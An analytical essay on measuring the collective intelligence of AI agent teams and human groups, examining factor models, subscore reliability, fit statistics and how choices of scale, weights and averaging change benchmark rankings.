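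In a hierarchical model, each narrower ability depends partly on the general one:

*narrower ability = loading × general factor + remainder*

In an invented example, if a group's attention and reasoning had loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 on the general factor, the two would correlate at 0.56, and the general score would be a useful guide to both. With loadings of 0.3 and 0.2, they would correlate at 0.06, and the general score would be almost useless as a guide to either. The model in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* is hierarchical, so its three factors are compatible with the general factor that Riedl and colleagues reported from a data set of the same size.

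This is a good reply to the claim that finding several factors rules out a general one, but it works only if the narrower abilities are correlated. In the 745 teams the correlations were around zero, so there was nothing for a general factor to summarise.

### When subscores are worth reporting

A subscore can be less informative than it looks, because it is based on fewer tests than the total, so luck affects it more. Sometimes the total is a better measure of an ability than the subscore meant to measure it.

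Suppose a system has one subscore for coordination and one for negotiation, with the same spread of results. Let *r* be their reliability, the share of the differences between systems that is real and not luck, and let *ρ* be the correlation between the two underlying abilities. The negotiation subscore accounts for a share *r* of the real differences in negotiation. The total of both subscores accounts for

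*r(1 + ρ)² / (2 + 2rρ)*

Three invented cases show what follows:

| Reliability | Correlation between abilities | Explained by the subscore | Explained by the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.90 | 60% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 60% | 41% |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 90% | 90% |

In the first case, the coordination tests provide so much information about negotiation that the total measures negotiation ability better than the negotiation subscore does. Publishing the subscores separately would mostly add noise. In the second case, the abilities are as weakly related as the two factors in *High-performing teams*, and the subscore is clearly worth having. In the third, more testing has made the subscore reliable enough to match the total, but it still adds little because the abilities are so similar. Developers can test agents many more times than they could test a group of students, so for AI systems the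 similarity of the abilities will often matter more than reliability.

Applied to Zhou's results, this suggests that separate scores for mathematics and coding would add little, because groups ranked almost the same in both. Performance in chess and writing had little in common, so the case for separate scores for these is much stronger, provided that each score is reliable.

Another test is whether the subscores predict different things. *The Task Space* gives an example from personality psychology, where researchers had combined sociability and energy into a single trait, extroversion. Leaetta Hough argued in 1992 that they should have kept the two apart, because energy predicted success at work and sociability didn't. The same test could apply to agent systems. If a group's memory score predicts how well it handles long projects and its attention score doesn't, separate scores are useful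 to someone planning a long project, whatever the factor analysis shows.

### Systems that a profile can't rank

A profile shows that one system is better than another only if that system does at least as well on every score and better on at least one. This happens less often as the number of scores grows. If the scores are unrelated and there are no ties, the chance that one of two equally good systems beats the other on every score is 1 in 2 with two scores, 1 in 4 with three, and 1 in 128 with eight, which is the number of McGrath's types.

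A clear winner is more likely when the scores correlate positively, but the separate scores then add less information beyond the total. Profiles are therefore harder to use for ranking systems when they are more informative. A developer can exploit this by advertising its system's highest score.

Someone choosing one system must still decide how much each score matters. A profile lets buyers weight the scores to suit their own work, which the maker of an index may know nothing about. If the density figures applied to a company's agents, for example, the company would want a dense network when coordination made up more than about 26% of its work and a sparse one when it made up less. A regulator may not need weights, since it could set a separate limit for each dangerous ability and act when a system crossed any of them.

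## Does shared variance show a property of the group?

If groups have a general ability, one score can guide a buyer even on work that nobody has tested. The main evidence for such an ability is that results on different tasks correlate and that a single factor accounts for much of the variance. But some groups could do better than others on every task because they are better organised, because they have more capable members, or because the other groups did not try very hard.

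### What the percentage adds

Zhou and colleagues found that one factor accounted for 66.3% of the variance in agents' results, and Woolley and colleagues found 43% in their first experiment with people. These figures look like extra evidence on top of the correlations between tasks, but they mostly restate them. If a battery has *k* tasks with an average correlation of *r*, the first principal component has to account for at least

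*(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k*

of the variance. To see why, put every task on a scale where its results have a variance of 1, so the total variance is *k*. Then add up each group's results and divide by the square root of *k*. The variance of this simple combination is 1 + (k − 1)r. The first principal component is the combination with the largest possible variance (when the squares of the weights add up to 1), so it can't account for less.

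With five tasks and an average correlation of 0.55, the minimum is 64%, only about two points below the figure for agents. With Woolley's average correlation of 0.28, the minimum is 42%, one point below her figure.

The minimum also depends on the number of tasks. Two tasks with a correlation of 0.28 would give 64%, the same as Zhou's five tasks, while ten tasks that all correlated with each other at 0.28 would give 35%. Percentages are therefore hard to compare between batteries with different numbers of tasks.

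Some of this variance isn't shared between tasks, because the component also includes some of the variance specific to each task. If every pair of tasks had the same correlation *r*, a one-factor model would attribute only a share *r* of the variance to the factor, which would be 28% for Woolley's average correlation and 55% for Zhou's.

A correlation of 0.55 is still high and needs an explanation. The percentage just doesn't help to choose one.

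### How well one factor fits the agents

Zhou and colleagues also cite their model's CFI of 0.967. The CFI measures how much better a model fits than one in which no two tasks correlate. Commonsense, mathematics and coding correlate at about 0.85, so almost any model that links these three will fit much better than one with no correlations.

Another common index, the RMSEA, measures how badly the model fits for each degree of freedom, meaning each way in which the data could contradict it:

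*RMSEA = √((χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1)))*

Here χ² is the chi-squared statistic, df is the degrees of freedom and N is the number of groups. Researchers usually want a value below about 0.08 and treat anything above 0.10 as a poor fit.

Zhou and colleagues report a chi-squared of 30.6 but not the degrees of freedom or the RMSEA. A standard one-factor model uses five loadings to reproduce the ten correlations among five tasks, which leaves 5 degrees of freedom. With 108 groups, the RMSEA would then be √(25.6 / 535), or about 0.22. The RMSEA can overstate misfit in models with few degrees of freedom, but 0.22 is far above the usual limits for acceptable fit.

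The chess and writing tasks show part of the problem. Their correlations with the other tasks suggest a loading of about 0.5 for each, so the model predicts a correlation of about 0.25 between them, but the observed correlation is 0.09. Chess also correlates at 0.51 with commonsense but at only 0.34 with mathematics, although groups rank in almost the same order on commonsense and mathematics.

The effective sample is also smaller than 108 groups, because these are 54 designs, each run once with two rounds of answers and once with three. In the published scores, the extra round changed a design's ACI by only 1.8 points on average, on a scale with a standard deviation of 15, so the two versions are close to being repeated measurements of the same group. With 54 groups and the same correlations, the chi-squared would fall to about 15 and the RMSEA to about 0.20. The test would still reject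 the one-factor model, but with a p-value of about 0.01 instead of less than 0.001.

### Where the differences between groups come from

Zhou and colleagues publish an ACI score for every group, so anyone can calculate which groups the variation comes from:

| Groups | Number | What differs between them | Standard deviation of ACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All groups | 108 | Models, network, size, rounds | 15.0 |
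| Copies of one model | 32 | Model, size, rounds | 21.2 |
| Five different models | 56 | Models, network, rounds | 8.0 |
| All eight models | 20 | Network, rounds | 5.5 |

Groups made of copies of one model are fewer than a third of the sample but contribute about three quarters of the total variance in ACI. They all have fully connected networks, so their organisation hardly differs. The choice of model accounts for 98% of the variance among them.

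Strong correlations between tasks are unsurprising when so many groups in the sample contain only a weak model or only a strong one. Without the groups made of copies of a single model, the standard deviation of ACI would fall to about 7.5, and the correlations would probably fall too. As a rough illustration, if the variance that tasks share shrank to a quarter of its size and the variance specific to each task stayed the same, an average correlation of 0.55 would drop to 0.23. The task-specific variance would probably shrink as well, so the real drop might be smaller. Other researchers could check this with the data Zhou and colleagues have released.

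The last row of the table better supports the idea that groups have abilities of their own. All 20 of those groups had the same eight members, yet their scores ranged from 90 to 111. Organisation made a real difference, though it produced a much smaller spread than the choice of models did.

Zhou and colleagues reach a different conclusion about the relative importance of the two, largely because of skill congruence, the correlation between agents' ability and their number of links. That correlation is undefined in the 38 fully connected groups, which include all 32 groups of copies.

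If Zhou and colleagues filled the gaps with a constant such as zero, their forecasting model could use that constant to identify the 38 groups, which have an average ACI of 91, compared with 105 for the other 70. Some of the importance they attribute to teamwork would then come from identifying these groups, most of which are copies of one model. If they left the 38 groups out, the result applies only to the other 70, where members' average ability varies much less. In either case, the finding that skill congruence accounts for more than half of the total importance is weak evidence that teamwork matters more than ability.

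### Members' ability passed through the group

The simplest rival explanation is that the factor reflects the members' individual abilities. Suppose a researcher tests people alone on five tasks, randomly assigns them to groups on paper and averages each group's results. With enough groups, the averages would correlate across tasks just as strongly as the individual results did, because averaging reduces the shared variance and the task-specific variance in the same proportion. Factor analysis would then find a general factor even though the members had never worked together.

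A group can score much higher than its average member even if its members never interact. In 2012, Kosinski and colleagues had people take an IQ test alone, then combined their answers by taking the most common answer to each question. The individuals had an average IQ of 122, while groups of 12 scored 145.

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) applies the psychologist Ivan Steiner's classification of group tasks to language models. In a compensatory task, the group's result is a statistical combination of its members' estimates, so their errors can cancel out. In a disjunctive task, one member's right answer is enough if the group recognises it. In both kinds of task, more capable members will tend to produce better group results even if they never communicate. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* distinguishes groups that average their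 parts from groups with synergy, but both kinds of group could produce the same general factor.

This explanation fits the ACI study well because a single model can do all five tasks alone. Ilić and Gignac also reported a general factor in single models. If models that are good at mathematics are usually good at coding too, the same will be true of groups made of those models. Even in single models, it isn't clear what the factor represents. In their subtitle, Ilić and Gignac ask whether it indicates artificial general intelligence or "achievement", meaning what the models have learned. Models' scores on different tests also don't always rise together. In the more recent *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, models that did well on one safety benchmark tended to do badly on another.

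For people, the strongest case that shared variance reflects members' individual intelligence comes from *Smart groups of smart people* (Bates and Gupta, 2016), which tried to replicate Woolley's findings. Across its three studies of 312 people in total, individual intelligence explained around 80% of the differences in group performance. When Bates and Gupta combined two of the studies to estimate the underlying group factor separately from luck and task-specific skills, individual intelligence accounted for all of it. The ability to read emotions from people's eyes had no effect on that factor and only a modest effect on one of the group tests.

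Woolley and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.15 between members' average intelligence and *c*, or about 2% of the variance. The choice of tasks probably explains much of the gap between 2% and 80%. Bates and Gupta gave groups tests like those in ordinary IQ tests, such as filling in missing letters, listing words and completing visual patterns. Groups' scores on the missing-letter and word-listing tests correlated at 0.80. One bright person can do much of this work for the whole group, but probably contributes less to a moral judgment or a shared shopping plan. Zhou's examination questions, mathematics and coding tasks seem closer to Bates and Gupta's tests than to Woolley's.

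Luke Rowe, John Hattie and Robert Hester pooled the available research on people in two meta-analyses in 2021. On average, *c* correlated at 0.26 with performance on tasks outside the battery, compared with only 0.06 for members' average intelligence. This favours a group ability, but the second figure comes from just five samples. In three earlier meta-analyses, which covered much more research on groups, members' intelligence correlated with group performance at about 0.28. Only about a fifth of the samples in the 2021 review were large enough to detect a correlation of this size reliably. In *High-performing teams*, which Rowe and Hattie later wrote with John Munro, individual and collective measures both correlated with marks for group assignments at 0.40 to 0.47, so neither had a clear advantage.

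Most of these studies also gave individuals and groups different tests, which biases the comparison against individual intelligence. A group's score on one set of group tasks may predict its score on another partly because both sets involve the same kind of work and the same members do most of it. To find out what the group adds, researchers should give individuals and groups equivalent versions of the same tests.

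Defenders of *c* can reply that in Riedl and colleagues' pooled data from 1,356 groups, how people worked together predicted the score better than their abilities did. If the factor were only members' ability, ability should have been the best predictor. This is a good reply, and the human evidence for it is much better than the evidence from agents. But as *High-performing teams* points out, the researchers pooled only their own studies, which all used the same online battery from MIT. They left out other published tests of collective intelligence, most of which point to different conclusions.

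Skill congruence also complicates the reply, because its calculation uses members' abilities. When it predicts performance well, those abilities are part of the reason. Process and ability therefore can't always be separated, since a group that lets its best mathematician do the mathematics is using both.

### The dispute over the human data

Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson doubt that a general factor is needed to explain the results from human groups. In *The Structure of Group Task Performance* (2017), they re-examined six published samples that researchers had used as evidence for *c* and found that the factor explained little of the variance on many of the tasks.

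Rowe and his co-authors' figures help show how this can be true when the first factor seems to account for over 40% of the variance. In Woolley's second experiment, the reported 44% includes some of the variance specific to each task. The average squared loading, which leaves that out, was only 22%. Across eight samples from various researchers, it was about 30%.

These loadings are low, but tests of individual intelligence can have equally low ones. When 85 students took a short IQ test individually, a single factor fitted the results very well, yet the average squared loading was also 30%. Rejecting *c* for this reason alone would mean rejecting that test's general factor too.

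Credé and Howardson also suggest two ways in which the correlations could have come out too high. One is low effort. As an invented example, suppose 10% of groups don't try and score two standard deviations lower than the rest on every task. Even if nothing else connected the tasks, any two would correlate at about 0.26, almost as high as the average Woolley found. A few bored groups could therefore produce something that looks like a general ability. Groups of AI agents could have a similar problem if one model often gave its answers in the wrong format.

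Group results also reflect individual performance. If the same fast reader helps a group with three tasks, that person will raise the group's results on all three.

In *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied that Credé and Howardson had misinterpreted the loadings, and that the data didn't support the claim that members' effort and abilities had inflated the correlations. They agreed that researchers need better measures and a better understanding of what causes the factor and when it appears.

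Whether low effort counts as an artifact depends partly on whether it continues outside the experiment. A group that makes little effort both in the laboratory and at work has a stable characteristic that a manager would want to know about, unlike a group that only disliked the experiment. Testing whether the results predict the group's later work can help distinguish these cases, but more factor analysis of the same results can't.

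If leadership, communication and decision-making skills each help with many tasks, together they can produce one strong factor, much as Godfrey Thomson's overlapping samples of small abilities did. A score could then predict a team's effectiveness well without measuring any single ability. In the World Economic Forum's *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017), Credé says that because all these skills matter, group dynamics are too complex for one general factor to predict effectiveness, but that doesn't quite follow.

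Barlow and Dennis report the result that is hardest for either side to explain. Their article *‘Collective intelligence’ is not necessarily present in virtual groups* (LSE Business Review, 2017) describes their study of 324 people in 86 groups that worked together by text chat. The groups brainstormed, chose between alternatives, negotiated a shared task and did a more complex task that needed all of these skills. The average correlation between tasks was −0.05, and no single factor appeared in any combination of three or more tasks.

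Before the main study, Barlow and Dennis gave the same tasks to 91 people working alone. A general factor appeared in those results and correlated with a standard intelligence test at 0.32, so the tasks could reveal a general ability, at least in individuals. But in the groups, members' intelligence was unrelated to performance, except on tasks such as brainstorming that don't require agreement, apparently because conversation can prevent people from using their abilities. This contradicts the claims that every group has a *c* and that members' ability always affects the group's results.

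The battery had only four tasks, and Rowe and his co-authors question their reliability. Groups' results on the complex task, running a sweet factory, correlated at only 0.02, 0.01 and 0.15 with their results on the other three, although it was supposed to need the same skills. Text chat can't be the whole explanation, because Woolley's collaborators found a general factor in groups that communicated only by online text. The studies differed in their tasks, scoring and participants, so it is hard to tell which of these mattered.

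### An experiment that would decide

In all these human studies, members, effort and organisation vary together. Researchers can separate them in studies of AI agents by putting identical members in every group.

To test whether organisation gives groups a general ability, researchers could build every group from the same agents, such as four copies of one model, and give each group the same token budget. They would vary only the organisation, which He and colleagues define as the rule that determines which messages each agent writes and reads. One group might debate, another report to a coordinator, and a third use a shared board that each agent can read only once.

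No member should be able to solve the tasks alone. When the decisive facts are split between agents, only interaction can combine them, as He and colleagues point out. The battery could include diagnosing a fault from separate instrument readings, planning a route when each agent knows about different roads, and negotiating a contract when each party's limits are private. These tasks need different kinds of exchange, so success on all of them would be more surprising than success on three sets of examination questions. Tasks that a lone agent could solve belong in a separate battery, since He and colleagues found that interaction worked very differently on them.

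The different explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Expected correlations between tasks |
|---|---|
| The factor is members' ability | Close to zero, because members don't differ |
| Some organisations are better in general | Positive across most pairs of tasks |
| Each task needs its own organisation | Close to zero, or negative for some pairs |

The experiment would need about 98 organisations to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.28 between two tasks. Researchers should also run each organisation repeatedly, because luck weakens the measured correlation. If half the variance in the results on each task came from luck, a true correlation of 0.56 would be measured as 0.28.

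A badly designed organisation that never passed on some of the facts would fail every task. A few of these could create a factor that looks like a general ability, just as groups that don't try can. Researchers should therefore check that the factor remains when they leave out such organisations, and that it predicts results on a new kind of task.

Some existing data come close to this design. The 20 groups in the ACI study that contained all eight models differed only in their networks and number of rounds, so researchers could already check whether the groups' results correlate across tasks. But the groups used only ten different networks, and one model could have done every task alone.

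Chmait and colleagues' grid game also tested identical searching agents under five kinds of cooperation. Across the five, scores on the smallest and largest grids correlate at −0.18, which is no evidence of a general ability. However, five cases are far too few to rule one out, and one of the methods added an extra agent. The evidence from the search algorithms in *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks* is mixed, because dense networks helped with three kinds of work but not with negotiation.

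If a factor appeared with identical members, the next step would be to replace the model and rerun the same organisations. If their ranking stayed roughly the same, designers could reuse a good organisation when a new model came out. If the ranking changed, the score would describe how well a particular model suited a particular organisation, and every new model would need a new test.

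## Do rankings survive the choice of scales, weights and averages?

To turn a group's results into one score, someone has to choose a scale and a weight for each task, and a kind of average. These choices can change which group comes first, even when the results stay the same. People who believe in a general factor have to make these choices too.

### What a scale allows people to say

Zhou and colleagues report that one of their five-agent groups has an ACI of 108.4, which is 9.7% higher than the 98.8 of a more expensive group. That percentage depends on the scale they borrowed from IQ tests, which has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. On a scale with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same groups would score 556 and 492, and the first score would be 13% higher. On a scale with a mean of 0, the second group's score would be negative and the percentage would make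 no sense.

Measurement theory has a test for such claims. A statement about scores is meaningful if it stays true under every permitted change of scale. Which changes are permitted depends on the kind of scale:

| Scale | Permitted changes | Example | Meaningful statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Anything that keeps the order | Places in a race | X came before Y |
| Interval | A new zero and a new unit | Temperature in Celsius | The gap between X and Y is twice the gap between Y and Z |
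| Ratio | A new unit | Cost | X costs 75% more than Y |

ACI scores are on an interval scale at best. It is meaningful to say that the two groups are 0.64 standard deviations apart, because that is true whatever mean and standard deviation the scale has. It is also meaningful to say that the second group cost 75% more to run, because that is true in yuan or dollars.

The share of right answers has a natural zero, but percentage changes in it can still mislead. A group that improves from 80% to 90% gives 12.5% more right answers and half as many wrong ones. Both figures describe the test results correctly, but neither measures how much more able the group has become.

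Averages have a similar problem. Suppose one task in a battery is scored out of 100 and another in thousands of dollars earned. Switching the second task to dollars multiplies its results by 1,000, so it would dominate an ordinary average. A geometric mean, which multiplies the results instead of adding them, would keep the same ranking because every system's mean would rise by the same factor. But it doesn't work with negative numbers, and its ranking can change if the zero point moves.

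Standardising each task, as the ACI formula does, replaces the original units with the spread of results among the groups in the sample. If researchers added groups that varied widely at chess, a given difference in chess results would count for less, and two existing groups could swap places in the ranking.

### Three averages and three rankings

Here are three invented systems whose results on four tasks are all on the same scale, from 0 to 1:

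| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.700 | 0.520 | 0.625 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.500 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.663 | 0.643 | 0.375 |

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. The geometric mean is the fourth root of the product of the four results. The mean win rate is the share of rivals that a system beats, averaged over the tasks. On Task 1, for instance, C beats both rivals and gets 1, A beats one and gets 0.5, and B beats neither and gets 0.

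The arithmetic mean ranks the systems A, C, B. The geometric mean ranks them B, C, A, and the win rate ranks them A, B, C. Each ranking is calculated correctly, and all three averages are common.

These methods differ mainly in compensation, the extent to which a high score on one task can make up for a low score on another. With the arithmetic mean, A can make up each point it loses on Task 4 with a point on any other task. With the geometric mean, A would rank below B even with perfect scores on the other three tasks, because its mean would rise only to 0.56. The win rate ignores margins, so A's very low score on Task 4 hurts its ranking no more than a narrow last place would.

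Changing the weights can have the same effect as changing the average. If Task 4 gets 32% of the weight instead of 25%, and the other tasks share the rest equally, the arithmetic mean ranks the systems B, C, A. This reverses the order of A and B and gives the same ranking as the geometric mean.

### A dial for compensation

The arithmetic and geometric means belong to a family called generalised means:

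*M = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)*

Here *s₁* to *sₙ* are the results, and *p* sets how much compensation to allow. At *p* = 1 the score is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, the score approaches the geometric mean, and at *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalises low results even more. As *p* falls without limit, the score approaches the system's worst result. For the systems above, *p* = 0.5 gives another ranking: C, B, A.

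Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes calculating the score for every *p* from −1 to 1 and averaging the results. He was responding to a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2025. It scores a model in ten areas, such as mathematics, memory and visual processing, and takes the arithmetic mean. Fourati argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in all the essential areas, so excellence in one shouldn't make up for failure in another. His calculations use the published scores for two OpenAI models:

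| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Average over the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

GPT-5 never ranks below GPT-4, since it did at least as well in every area. But the size of its lead depends on the average used. Its score is about twice GPT-4's under the arithmetic mean and more than three times as high under Fourati's average.

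The 16% also depends on how Fourati handles zeros. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, so its true geometric mean is zero. Fourati avoids this result by replacing zeros with one in a million. With one in a thousand, GPT-5's geometric mean would have been about 31%. Fourati also simulates a model that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30% for memory storage. Its arithmetic mean would be just three points higher than GPT-5's, but its geometric mean would be about 55%. A developer who wanted to raise the geometric mean would therefore work on memory first, which may not be what users need.

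Fourati supports his average by comparing it with results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18%. GPT-5's 24% is closer to those scores than 58% is. This is weak evidence, because his average and the puzzle scores have no common unit, and harder or easier puzzles would have given a different match. Fourati himself says that no single number can fully capture general intelligence, and he recommends publishing the whole curve.

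There is a stronger case for limiting how much a high score can make up for a low one when one ability depends on another. An agent team that can't pass on facts will fail at any job that needs shared facts, however well its members reason. If the tasks are separate jobs, a high score on one can reasonably make up for a low score on another, because a company using the team can give the job it does badly to someone else.

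### What went wrong with computers and countries

Computer engineers argued about this in the 1980s. They often timed a machine on several programs, divided each time by a reference machine's time on the same program, and averaged the ratios. In *How not to lie with statistics* (1986), Philip Fleming and John Wallace showed that taking the arithmetic mean of such ratios leads to mistaken conclusions.

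Suppose computer X runs two programs in 1 and 10 seconds, and computer Y runs them in 10 and 1. Dividing Y's times by X's gives ratios of 10 and 0.1, whose arithmetic mean is about 5, so Y appears to take about five times as long as X. Dividing X's times by Y's gives 0.1 and 10, so X appears to take about five times as long as Y. Fleming and Wallace recommended the geometric mean, which is 1 in both cases.

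Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong". He argued that what matters is the time a computer needs to finish its work. In his example, three computers run two programs, each with 100 million operations, and the mean speeds are in millions of operations per second:

| Computer | Program 1 | Program 2 | Total time | Arithmetic mean speed | Geometric mean speed | Harmonic mean speed |
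|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 s | 1,000 s | 1,001 s | 50.1 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 10 s | 100 s | 110 s | 5.5 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 20 s | 20 s | 40 s | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Computer 1 is the fastest by the arithmetic mean, although it takes 25 times as long as Computer 3 to finish both programs. The harmonic mean ranks the computers correctly because it equals total operations divided by total time. Smith advised totaling the times before comparing the computers with a reference machine.

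Smith is right if the buyer knows what work the computer will do. The geometric mean is easier to defend when the programs are only a sample of many possible uses and nobody knows how common each use will be. SPEC, an industry body that publishes widely used processor tests, uses geometric means for its headline scores. A company that already knows its agents' workload would do better to follow Smith and add up each team's expected hours, costs or errors.

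The Human Development Index went through a similar change. The United Nations Development Programme created it in 1990 to compare countries by health, education and income. It originally used the arithmetic mean of the three, so a country could fully make up for poor health with high income. In 2010 the agency switched to a geometric mean to limit this.

That solved one problem but made the rate at which one achievement compensated for another vary from country to country. In a country with a health score of 0.60 and an income score of 0.10, raising the income score by 0.01 has the same effect as raising the health score by 0.06, because each is a 10% increase. In a country where the two scores are equal, a rise of 0.01 in either has the same effect. The economist Martin Ravallion objected that the new formula placed a far lower implicit value on extra years of life in poor countries than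 in rich ones. Anyone who uses a geometric mean for agent systems should check what trade-offs it implies at the scores those systems have.

A 2008 handbook on composite indices by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recommends recalculating an index many times with different plausible scales, weights and averages, then reporting how much the rankings change. A simple version of this test for systems A, B and C keeps the arithmetic mean and treats every possible set of weights as equally likely. A then beats B under 68% of the weightings and C under 63%. C beats B under only 49%, so C's second place under equal weights depends heavily on that choice of weights.

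### Equal weights and unequal influence

A component's influence on a composite index depends on its weight, how much it varies and how it correlates with the other components. *Weights as Importance in Composite Indicators* (Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo, 2011) describes the usual index as a weighted arithmetic average whose weights are supposed to express each component's importance, and people often read them that way.

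*Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2013) measures each component's influence on the index with the correlation ratio, the share of the index's variation that the component can account for by itself. If the relationship between the two is linear, this ratio equals their squared correlation. The paper found that components' relative weights hardly ever match their relative influence.

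The published correlations between the ACI study's five tasks show how large the mismatch can be. If the tasks were standardised and each had 20% of the weight, their influence would be:

| Task | Weight | Share of the index's variance it accounts for by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 20% | 88% |
| Commonsense | 20% | 83% |
| Mathematics | 20% | 80% |
| Writing | 20% | 42% |
| Game | 20% | 38% |

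The shares add up to more than 100% because the tasks overlap. Coding and chess have the same weight, but coding has more than twice the influence because it correlates strongly with commonsense and mathematics.

Giving chess and writing more weight can't make all five tasks equally influential. With these correlations, that would require a negative weight on coding, so a group would lose points for writing better code. Paruolo and colleagues found the same kind of problem when they analysed five real indices, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables. Because of the correlations, often no set of ordinary weights could give the components their stated importance.

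An index-maker can still publish each task's influence on the score next to the task's weight. Readers would then know that the score depends mostly on coding, commonsense and mathematics.

### Letting the tasks vote

Some benchmark designers avoid choosing a common scale by using only rankings. HELM, a benchmark from Stanford University, ranks models by their mean win rate, whereas GLUE, an earlier and narrower set of nine language-understanding tasks from 2018, averaged their scores. HELM's method in effect treats each task's ranking of the models as a vote.

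Voting has well-known problems of its own. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more candidates can satisfy all these conditions:

- It produces a consistent ranking whatever the voters' rankings are.
- If every voter ranks A above B, so does the result.
- No single voter always decides the result.
- The order of A and B depends only on how voters rank those two, and not on the other candidates.

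*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) applies the theorem to benchmarks and points out that win rates violate the last condition. In the earlier example, A beats B by win rate. Suppose two weak systems enter, one scoring 0.30 on every task and the other 0.20. B beats both on every task, while A loses to both on Task 4. B's win rate becomes 0.75 and A's 0.69, so B moves into first place although neither A nor B has changed. A developer could enter weak systems deliberately to change the ranking in this way.

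Zhang and Hardt tested how easily rankings change on 18 benchmarks. For the 11 that used win rates, they ranked the top fifth of the models and searched for the weaker models that would change this ranking most when added to the comparison. On more than half of these benchmarks, at least one top model could move by at least half the length of the ranking.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to averages of scores, which use more information than rankings. For the seven benchmarks that used averages, Zhang and Hardt therefore simulated replacing some of the correct answers on a task with random ones. This shrinks the differences between models on that task but keeps their expected order, so it works like lowering the task's weight. The worst combination of these changes they found reversed the order of 54% of model pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard and 11% on GLUE.

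The difference is largely due to how much the tasks agree. Rankings changed most easily on benchmarks whose tasks ranked models differently. Among benchmarks that use averages, the correlation between this disagreement and the share of reversed pairs was 0.96. An index of agent systems that covers a wide range of work will probably have the same problem.

These are worst cases, and some of the changes are not really "irrelevant", because replacing 99% of the answers on a task nearly removes it from the benchmark. When Zhang and Hardt kept at least half the answers on every task, the worst combination reversed 13% of pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which is still enough to matter to someone choosing between two similar systems. The software package *BenchBench* (Social Foundations of Computation, 2024) lets others run such checks on their own benchmarks.

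Voting can also fail to produce a ranking. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) compared models by majority vote across different measures of the same task, such as accuracy, running time and answer length. On a set of formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. They found similar cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects they searched. Teams of agents also often trade accuracy against time and cost, so a buyer comparing them could find such a cycle.

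But the searches were designed to find problem cases. Across all the combinations of models and measures that Gordienko and colleagues tested, majority voting gave a consistent ranking 94% of the time. The ranking was always consistent with three measures of accuracy, as expected, since they differ only in how strictly they treat answer format. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, it was consistent 81% of the time.

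If there is no consistent ranking, Gordienko and colleagues suggest checking whether one system still beats every other. If none does, they recommend a shortlist, which is the smallest set of systems that each beat every system outside the set. Of 80 data sets from the OpenML collection, 40 gave a full ranking and another 21 gave a clear winner. All but one of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist smaller than the full list. A buyer may find a shortlist more useful than a forced ranking, since they can then choose from it using the measure that matters most for the work.

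### Indices of AI models today

The research organisation Epoch AI takes a different approach with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks even if no model has taken all of them. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

*predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (capability − difficulty)))*

Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope *a*, which measures how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. The fitting procedure estimates these values by matching the known scores as closely as possible. If a benchmark's slope were 0.1, the predicted score would be 50% for a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty and 73% for a model whose capability is 10 points higher.

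This lets Epoch predict how a model would do on a benchmark it hasn't taken. It also avoids hand-picked weights, although someone still chooses the benchmarks. But it relies on the strong assumption that one number per model is enough to predict every benchmark score. If one agent team were better at coding and another at negotiating, the curves would mispredict both teams' scores. Because the index's zero and unit are arbitrary, it is meaningless to say that one model is 10% more capable than another.

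Revising an index can change scores as much as changing the models can. Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index that combines several benchmarks, and it revises the index periodically. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on version 4.1.1 and 53 on version 4.3. Someone who compared the newer score with another model's score on the older version could easily rank the two models in the wrong order. An index of agent systems should therefore always carry a version number.

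A stable index can still have poor construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks. Tests of the same ability should correlate (convergent validity), and the correlations should distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity). The ACI study's tasks may fail the second check, since three of them rank groups almost identically.

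Many benchmark designers don't settle what they are measuring before they choose a formula. *Measuring what Matters* found that 78.2% of the benchmarks it reviewed defined the ability they were testing, but almost half of those definitions were contested. About 61% described the ability as a combination of parts. The reviewers recommend measuring such parts separately, which would at least let readers try other weights.

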